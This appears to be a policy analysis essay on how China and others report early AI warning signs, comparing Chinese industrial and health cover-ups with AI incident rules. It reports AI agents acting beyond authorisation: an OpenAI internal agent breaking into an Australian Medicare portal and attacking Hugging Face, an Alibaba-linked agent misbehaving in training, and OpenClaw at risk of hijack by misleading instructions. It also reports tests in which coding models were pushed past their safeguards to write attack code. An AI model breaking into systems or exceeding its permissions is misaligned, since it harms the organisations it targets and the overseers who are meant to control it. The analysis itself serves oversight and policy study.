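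TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in the same month, covers AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction and AI that escapes human control, but it is not binding either. The committee's April 2025 standard on basic security requirements has more practical force because it sets out how a provider should test a model before offering it to the public. It covers 31 risks in the categories of content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. An early draft, from February 2024, had also told developers to watch for models that might copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. Regulators could add tests for catastrophic risks to this existing standard, as Zhang and colleagues propose.

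One reason they have not used it may be that they consider these dangers remote. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, published a report on AI safety in November 2025. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, the institute ranked loss of control over very advanced AI as a "medium-low" priority. It judged the possible harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and still called for long-term monitoring.

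A national AI law could create a clear duty to report. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but the legislature's later plans were vaguer, and by the end of 2025 the law was apparently not an urgent priority. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants to go further and let the State Council suspend the development of especially dangerous AI. He acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

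China's four-hour limit applies to damaged networks and leaked data. Other jurisdictions have longer deadlines, but some were written with AI in mind. California requires large developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, which can be before anyone is hurt. From January 2027, New York's limit for safety incidents is 72 hours. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

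### Telling the maintainers before the ministry

China's best-known penalty for reporting a software flaw to the wrong people first was imposed on Alibaba Cloud, Alibaba's cloud computing arm. In November 2021 one of its engineers found a flaw in Log4j, a free program that a huge number of computer systems use to log their activity. The flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The engineer told the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit whose volunteers maintain Log4j. Security researchers normally do this so that maintainers can prepare a fix before attackers hear of the problem.

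The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology learned of the flaw from another source about two weeks later. In December it suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing cyber threat information, saying the company had not promptly reported the flaw to it.

The ministry, the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security had jointly issued new rules on software flaws, which took effect less than three months before the discovery. *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021) summarises their main requirement as prompt reporting by the providers of network products. Alibaba Cloud used Log4j in its own services but had not written it, so it is debatable whether the company was the "provider".

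The penalty was mild, since the company lost a status rather than a licence and was not fined. But Alibaba Cloud had not hidden anything. It had accurately warned the people best placed to act, and the ministry objected to not being told. Other firms could reasonably conclude that they should report flaws to the government quickly, which would also help with early AI warning signs. They could also conclude that sharing a warning abroad is risky, even when foreigners are the ones who can fix the problem.

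### An open database at DeepSeek

In January 2025, days after the R1 model made the Chinese developer DeepSeek world-famous, the cloud security company Wiz found one of DeepSeek's databases open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million lines of records, including users' conversations with the chatbot and secret keys to DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek promptly closed the database after Wiz reported it, and Wiz then published its findings.

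The public therefore heard of the problem from a foreign company that had gone looking for it. The episode was an ordinary security lapse, not a sign of dangerous AI, but it is a fair example of how the reporting rules apply to a leading AI developer. The incident measures did not yet exist, and even under them DeepSeek might have had nothing to report. The million lines of records may cover fewer than a million people, and the fact that the database was open does not prove that anyone copied it.

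The Cybersecurity Law sets a lower threshold for reporting leaks of personal data. Operators must tell users and the authorities when a leak "occurs or may have occurred", however few people it affects. This duty to report suspected leaks predates the 2025 amendment. Legislators could use the same wording in a rule on AI test results or on agents that act without authorisation.

### What developers have published

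In late 2025, critics said that none of China's leading AI companies had published a safety policy, which states the dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. They also said that some of the companies had released powerful models without publishing any tests for such abilities, and their main example was DeepSeek's V3.2.

In May 2024 three Chinese developers, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined 17 others at a summit in Seoul in committing to assess severe risks and publish safety frameworks. Zhang and colleagues found that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not published a framework. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that published the first such policy, dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards proved inadequate.

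Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a set of domestic commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They pledged to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and fix weaknesses promptly. A July 2025 revision added the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies joined. The pledges that Zhang and colleagues quote cover testing and fixing models, so a company could keep them all without publishing any results.

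DeepSeek has tested whether its models can copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, according to an unnamed source in the South China Morning Post. It has not released the findings, and critics doubt that the tests match the best ones elsewhere. Concordia AI surveyed 13 Chinese developers and found that three had published the results of any risk evaluation. Zhang and colleagues repeated this figure in June 2026 as evidence of a lasting gap between promises and practice. Their count of published safety policies dates from December 2025 and would miss any that appeared later.

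The main Chinese exception is the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute. In July 2025 it published a risk framework with Concordia AI, along with tests of models against it. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks, such as making it easier to obtain and spread harmful biological agents. A developer that adopted this framework would decide in advance which test results count as warnings, making it harder for its managers to dismiss them. But the laboratory is not one of the commercial companies whose models most people use.

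State researchers have published more about some commercial models than the companies have. CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI) and released the full results with its November 2025 report. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. People without expertise who asked for attack code got working code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could do real damage without changes. The models refused less than 40 per cent of more sophisticated attempts to get round their safeguards.

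These results are early AI warning signs of the first kind, a test showing help with weapons, although the weapons here are digital. An institute under the industry ministry found them and published them within the same report cycle, so the Chinese state can produce and publish bad news about Chinese models. But anyone could already download the models, and nobody can recall copies on people's own computers, so the tests would have been more useful before release.

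Researchers have also begun to disclose the second kind of sign, unauthorised behaviour in training. Around the turn of 2026, a technical paper by researchers linked to Alibaba described such behaviour by an AI agent called ROME. No rule clearly obliged them to publish this. The paper is the best evidence so far that a large Chinese company will let its researchers describe such an event openly. But a paper can come out weeks or months after the event, and regulators learn of the event this way only if they read the paper.

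Officials have been quickest to warn about the third kind, trouble in deployment. Early in 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a user's computer, spread rapidly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. In February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that misleading instructions, poor configuration or a hostile takeover could lead the agent to act without authorisation. In March the national computer emergency team warned that it might misinterpret its user and delete emails or important business data. The central authorities restricted its use in state-owned firms and government offices, and the industry alliance told organisations to monitor agents in real time and shut them down if they behaved abnormally.

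The authorities issued these warnings within weeks, without waiting for a disaster. They could do so more easily because an Austrian programmer had created OpenClaw, so a public warning about it did not embarrass any Chinese developer or any local government that had backed one.

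## Do the three cases predict how AI warning signs will be reported?

OpenClaw came from abroad. Several analysts in the United States expect China to stay silent about a danger that originates at home, because of how it has handled earlier disasters. If they are right, the events in Tianjin, Wuhan and Zhengzhou are a rough guide to how China would handle an early AI warning sign.

### The argument and who makes it

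*China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), a Foreign Affairs article by Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, is the best-known version of this argument. Drexel and Kelley, then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote that Chinese officials suppress bad news to protect their posts, so a small problem grows until nobody can contain it. In their account, censors then keep the disaster out of public memory, and firms and ministries learn little from it, a pattern Drexel and Kelley call "disaster amnesia". They also wrote that China is trying to overtake the United States in AI, and that challengers usually accept more risk than leaders.

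Their examples include the famine of the Great Leap Forward, the blood trade that infected at least a million people with HIV in the 1990s, SARS and COVID-19. They do not mention Tianjin or Zhengzhou, though both would have suited the argument.

Kelley went further in *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI* (August 2023), saying that whistleblowers in China have "essentially no protections" and that Beijing takes more care to hide accidents than to avoid them. Drexel and his colleague Caleb Withers repeated the warning in CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), citing an "outsized likelihood" that AI catastrophes would start in China. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026), Yaqiu Wang attributed the quietness of that debate to "control, not consent". If she is right, people in China who worry about AI have little chance to say so in public.

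None of these writers sets the argument out step by step. It needs four premises:

1. The past disasters share a cause.
2. That cause has survived the reforms.
3. AI warnings would pass through the same people and offices.
4. The motive to stay silent would be at least as strong.

Drexel and Kelley argue that the cause survived reform. They cite COVID-19, which came after Beijing had spent $850 million on public health systems meant to prevent another cover-up like SARS. They mostly assume that AI warnings would follow the same pattern, writing that there is "no reason to expect anything different".

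*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites Drexel and Kelley's article among works that use a supposed AI arms race with China to justify dropping established safety standards. That is a little unfair, since they urged American firms and the US government to strengthen their own safety work and conceded that AI disasters are "hardly unique to China". But other people can use their argument that way. A developer who believes a rival will hide its accidents may feel entitled to hurry, although the rival's secrecy does not make the developer's own systems safer.

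### A sample of famous failures

Tianjin, Wuhan and Zhengzhou are famous because many people died and people later learned that information had been concealed or delayed. Emergencies that officials report at once and contain rarely become famous. In an invented example, officials see 1,000 signs of danger, report 900 promptly and hide 100, and hidden dangers are ten times as likely as reported ones to end in disaster. Just over half of the disasters would then follow hidden signs, although officials hid only a tenth of the signs.

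| | Signs | Became disasters | Faded or were contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported promptly | 900 | 9 | 891 |
| Hidden | 100 | 10 | 90 |

Officials hid a tenth of the warning signs, but 10 of the 19 disasters, or 53 per cent, followed concealment. Studying only disasters would therefore suggest that officials hide about half of all bad news. Counting only known cover-ups would underestimate concealment, because most of the 90 hidden signs that did not lead to disaster would never come to light. Nobody knows which error is larger in China.

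Drexel and Kelley's list has the same bias, since it leaves out China's prompt announcement of bird flu in 2013, ten years before they wrote. But the death in Tumxuk stayed hidden for nearly five years, which suggests that many small concealments may never surface.

Evidence that wasn't selected for failures is a better guide than the three cases. The leaked prefecture emails and the studies of "blue-sky days" suggest that officials told their superiors a good deal but left out or adjusted information that would have hurt them. This supports a prediction that AI firms and officials will hold back the reports that would hurt them most, but it isn't enough to estimate how often.

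### One cause or several

The main motive was profit in Tianjin, stability maintenance in Wuhan and blame avoidance in Zhengzhou. Levels of government also behaved differently within a single disaster. Yang cites Mei's finding that the National Health Commission and the local authorities followed different logics in early 2020.

In all three disasters, the people who held the information stood to lose by passing it on, and those who needed it had no other quick way to get it. This similarity is weaker than a shared motive, but it applies to Ruihai's unregistered chemicals, the cases that Wuhan's hospitals did not enter in the network, and the names missing from Zhengzhou's lists.

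The shared cause is real, but most of it isn't distinctively Chinese. It applies to many firms and governments elsewhere too, such as a company that has lost its customers' data. In China, superiors also control local careers, the police may punish people who speak outside official channels, and censors limit what the public can correct. These factors mattered a great deal in Wuhan and less in Tianjin, where a private firm failed to file a form.

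### Reforms that stop short of AI

Automatic air monitors and reporting immunity for doctors have reduced concealment in their own fields. But Yang compares the disease reporting system that preceded Wuhan to the Maginot Line, the French border forts that the German army went around in 1940, and doubts that later reforms changed the political incentives. The false drawings that Chinese media reported at the Qinyuan coal mine in 2026 suggest that some firms still try to evade disclosure.

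In AI, the cause of concealed and delayed warnings remains mainly because reform has not reached the field, rather than because the cause has survived reform. No Chinese law gives immunity to an engineer who reports a suspected danger in a model and turns out to be wrong, so Kelley's remark about whistleblowers is nearly right for AI, though out of date for medicine. No instrument measures how dangerous a model is and sends the reading to Beijing, either.

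### Central regulators and a handful of firms

China's main AI regulator is a central agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China, so AI warnings would not pass from township to county to city as reports did in Zhengzhou. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, developers of services that can influence public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. *Red Lines* (Remler 2026) assesses seven leading developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. A regulator can monitor seven firms far more closely than it can monitor China's mines and chemical yards.

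Remler, who also works at CNAS, believes the state's power over AI companies goes beyond registration. Chinese rules give the authorities access to training data and to a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the law requires every company to help the intelligence services. He sees these rules as tools for political control rather than safety.

Remler's account seems to conflict with that of his former colleagues Drexel and Kelley. They describe a central government that hears bad news too late, while he describes one that can see almost anything it wants. Both can be right if the state has information it doesn't understand. In Tianjin, customs had an electronic record of the goods in Ruihai's yard, but nobody treated it as a warning. Model parameters are even harder to interpret. GLM-5, which Zhipu released in February 2026, has 744 billion of them, and an official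 who had them all would still need to test the model to learn about its dangers.

Provincial interests could still interfere with reporting, since most developers must report incidents to the Cyberspace Administration's provincial branch. Local governments have put money and prestige into AI. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* quotes a warning against provinces and cities all duplicating one another's projects, which could lead to overcapacity and "a tangle of bad debts". An official whose province has backed a developer would not welcome bad news from it, much as Tianjin's regulators did not welcome bad news about a yard they had approved.

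Outsiders can also test many Chinese models themselves, whereas they could not have run an equivalent check on Ruihai's warehouse. Most leading Chinese developers release open weights, so anyone can download and run their models. Remler cites a finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions.

This check works only after release, when nobody can recall the copies. It reveals what a model can do, but not what its developer knew, and it depends on somebody publishing the results promptly. According to Remler, the US Department of Commerce had published only three assessments of Chinese models by June 2026, all of them weeks or months after the models came out and after its analysts had finished the work. Evidently a government can delay publishing a test result even when the result embarrasses its rival.

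Foreign testing may also become a weaker check. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Reuters reported on 7 July 2026 that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. If they go ahead, foreign researchers could lose access to the models that most need testing.

Some experts in China also want early warnings. In September 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the AI researcher Zhang Hongjiang and the policy scholar Xue Lan joined foreign colleagues in calling for governments to prepare for AI emergencies, according to Zhang and colleagues. A national body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, now convenes companies and researchers. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) expect its handling of domestic difficulties and foreign tensions to shape debate on advanced AI in China and abroad. Such experts could question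 officials about AI risks, as visiting epidemiologists from Hong Kong and Taiwan questioned them about the Wuhan outbreak in January 2020. But the epidemiologists could ask about particular patients, while AI scientists can ask about a particular test only if they know it took place.

AI warnings would therefore mostly not pass through the same people and offices. But the developer takes the local government's place, because it is often the only holder of information about a test result or an odd event in training, as Ruihai was in Tianjin.

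### What silence would gain

A Chinese developer that reports a danger risks delaying its release, losing customers and irritating its provincial patron. Rivalry with the United States adds another risk. An essay from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that countries now compete over how AI risk is defined. A developer that published an alarming test result could expect foreign critics to quote it. Remler, for example, wants the US government to publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release, and he cites weaknesses in Chinese models as grounds for action.

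A hidden AI warning is also less likely to be exposed than a hidden physical disaster. Zhengzhou's officials hid victims' names, but relatives could ask where the victims were. A dangerous test result leaves no missing person, crater or smell, and its only trace may be a file on the company's servers. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* makes a similar point about treaties, that governments can count missiles but would find it much harder to discern everything an algorithm can do. In the model of the decision to report, a low chance of exposure and a high chance that the danger will come to nothing each make silence less risky.

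However, China's top leadership has become more worried about AI. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes a shift in Xi's tone by July from AI that "might go wrong" to AI that "is going wrong". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected further statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), including one in which Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control". Drexel and Kelley's portrait of a country with boundless faith in technology was already out of date by 2024, when the Carnegie Endowment described a significant change in how China's AI community talked about safety.

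Xi's concern makes it easier to tell Beijing about a danger, but it may not be enough. Zhengzhou's officials hid victims' names even though Beijing wanted an honest toll. But they were hiding evidence of their own failure, while a developer that finds a dangerous ability before release has not yet failed and can present the finding as proof of diligence. Its motive to hide the finding becomes much stronger once the model is public, because others could then ask why it released the model.

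People with nothing to hide may also fail to act on a warning because they don't understand it. China Media Project described an event at which a leading AI scientist surnamed Zhu complained that Chinese journalists and the officials responsible for promoting AI understand little about how it works. State media gave the speech little coverage. Officials who don't understand AI could make the same kind of mistake as Zhengzhou's leaders, who had clear warnings but did not grasp what they meant.

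If a developer has already released a model or deployed an agent, the motive to stay silent looks about as strong as it was in the earlier disasters, and it looks weaker if the developer has done neither.

### OpenAI and the Australian government

A recent Australian case offers a comparison. In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally, without the usual safeguards on its public models, set out to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal. Medicare is the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed.

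| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff there first notice the email | 84 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national AI and cyber security bodies learn of it | 92 |
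| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

Each gap has a different explanation. OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for the first 54 days. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the company found it in a review of billions of agent runs, begun after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI then knew for 29 days without telling the victim. The Australian government was responsible for the next nine days. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and the news then took more than a week to reach the top of government.

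Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the 29-day delay occurred because the company "wanted to understand more of the facts" first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He admitted that this was wrong and that it is better to inform people even with partial information. Officials in Wuhan could have given the same explanation for much of January 2020. China's 2025 incident rules handle this better because they let a firm send the basic facts first.

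The delay could have been much longer. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Kwon agreed the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed it. In messages, Australian officials worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to do so.

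Chinese law would probably not have forced an earlier report. The agent took aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no sign that it had accessed patient records, so the breach would have fallen below the numerical thresholds in the incident rules. Australia did not require such incidents to be reported either, though its government is now considering doing so.

The harm was slight, and one incident at one company can't establish how American developers behave. OpenAI also did eventually tell the victim, which counts in its favour. The company says it has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which agents did things nobody intended. Anthropic's agents have also broken into other organisations' websites, but the company told the inquiry that it had found no Australian cases. No Chinese developer has made disclosures on this scale. That could mean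 that Chinese agents have caused fewer incidents, that their developers have not looked for them, or that they have found incidents and not reported them.

### How much of the problem is Chinese

Most of the initial silence looks like something that could happen in any country. OpenAI took 29 days to pass on what it knew about a break-in, while news of Wuhan's first reported cluster reached the head of the national disease control centre in three days, because of a leak. The comparison is rough, because a virus keeps spreading during a delay, unlike a break-in that is already over. But it gives little support to the idea that a Chinese firm would be uniquely slow to pass on the first sign of trouble.

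The larger differences come later. Within eleven weeks of OpenAI's email, journalists had obtained it, an executive had answered questions from members of parliament, and a senator had got the government to release its internal correspondence. China published a thorough report on Zhengzhou after six months, but nearly seven years after the Wuhan outbreak it has published no full inquiry into the first weeks. Chinese citizens cannot force the government to open its files, and critics of a powerful firm or ministry depend on the central government taking their side.

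China is also unusual in punishing people and companies for telling the wrong audience, as it did with Li Wenliang and Alibaba Cloud. OpenAI was embarrassed because it told people too late, but a Chinese engineer who sees a danger has to worry about whom to tell as well as when.

The three disasters predict some things about AI in China much better than others, and how reporting is likely to fail depends on the kind of warning sign. The odds given for each kind are rough judgements.

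### Public harm

Tianjin is the closest of the three cases to an AI failure that hurts people or visibly breaks something, because nobody could have hidden the explosion. According to *Technological trade-offs*, more than 100 robotaxis suddenly stopped in Wuhan in spring 2026, stranding passengers on highways for up to two hours, and local media reported it. This may be a mild example of such a failure.

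There is about a 95 per cent chance that the public would hear of a serious accident within a day or two. The explanation of its cause is more likely to be false or incomplete. A firm or local government could blame a network fault or a careless operator, much as a township disguised the cause of a fatal factory explosion during the Zhengzhou floods. There is perhaps a 60 per cent chance that the first official account would omit or play down the AI system's part.

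An early report that named the model and described what its developer had known beforehand would be evidence against this prediction. If a deadly AI accident stayed hidden for weeks, even the confidence that such accidents quickly become public would be misplaced.

### A private test result

Of the three cases, Ruihai's unregistered chemicals are the best guide to what happens when a developer finds, before release, that its model can help people make weapons. In both situations, only the firm knows about the danger, and the regulator sees nothing missing from its records that would alert it.

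The developer might also choose not to run the tests. A rule that required firms to report bad results but not to test for them would reward firms that didn't test. Given how little China's leading commercial developers have published so far, there is about an 85 per cent chance that one of them would keep such a result from the public until after release.

The firm might also keep the result from the regulator, but this is much less certain, perhaps 60 per cent likely. Officials could ask about it during the assessment before release, and a firm on good terms with them might want them to hear it first. The prediction would fail if most of the seven leading developers began to publish unfavourable results with their models, or if leaked files showed that the Cyberspace Administration routinely receives them.

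### An unauthorised action inside a firm

When an AI agent behaves strangely in training, more people see the evidence than would see a test result. Engineers see the logs, and an outside server may also keep a record. The nearest parallel is Wuhan in late December 2019, where doctors noticed something odd and told their superiors, who then controlled where the news went.

If the firm contains the agent, it will most likely fix the problem quietly. Researchers might publish an account later, as they did with the agent called ROME. There is about an 80 per cent chance that regulators would hear nothing within a month, mainly because no rule clearly requires a report.

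If a Chinese developer's AI agent gets into another organisation's network, OpenAI's conduct is a better guide to how the developer would respond than any of the three disasters. The developer would probably wait until it understood what had happened before telling the victim, and there is about a 70 per cent chance that this would take more than a week. A foreign victim might wait longer, because the developer would have to consider how Beijing would react to a disclosure abroad. If a Chinese developer warned an outside victim within days, before anyone had traced the attack, that would be strong evidence against this prediction.

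### A warning that reaches a regulator

Once a central agency knows about a danger, the remaining risk is that the agency itself will withhold or misjudge the information. The closest case is the week after 14 January 2020, when health officials prepared for a pandemic in private and told the public that the risk was low. With an AI warning, the agency would probably order the firm to fix or delay the model and say nothing publicly until that was done. It might also misjudge the warning, or keep quiet about a model's ability to break into networks because that ability is useful to the state.

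This prediction is the least certain, at about 65 per cent, because there is evidence on both sides. A state institute has already published unfavourable tests of Chinese coding models. Delaying an unreleased model is also an easy remedy, like closing the poultry markets in 2013, so officials would have less reason to keep quiet. But a model that thousands of people have downloaded cannot be withdrawn, so officials are more likely to keep quiet in that case.

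In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which may give the US government a new way to learn of incidents in China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the channel would let each side promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report. The two governments' September statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), don't define an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the channel.

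The channel can carry only what each government already knows, so it doesn't help when a firm hides a problem. But it offers a clear test of what Beijing does with a warning once it has one. If China used the channel to report a problem at a Chinese developer before foreigners noticed, or publicly named a major Chinese model as dangerous before the model had hurt anyone, the comparison with January 2020 would look wrong.
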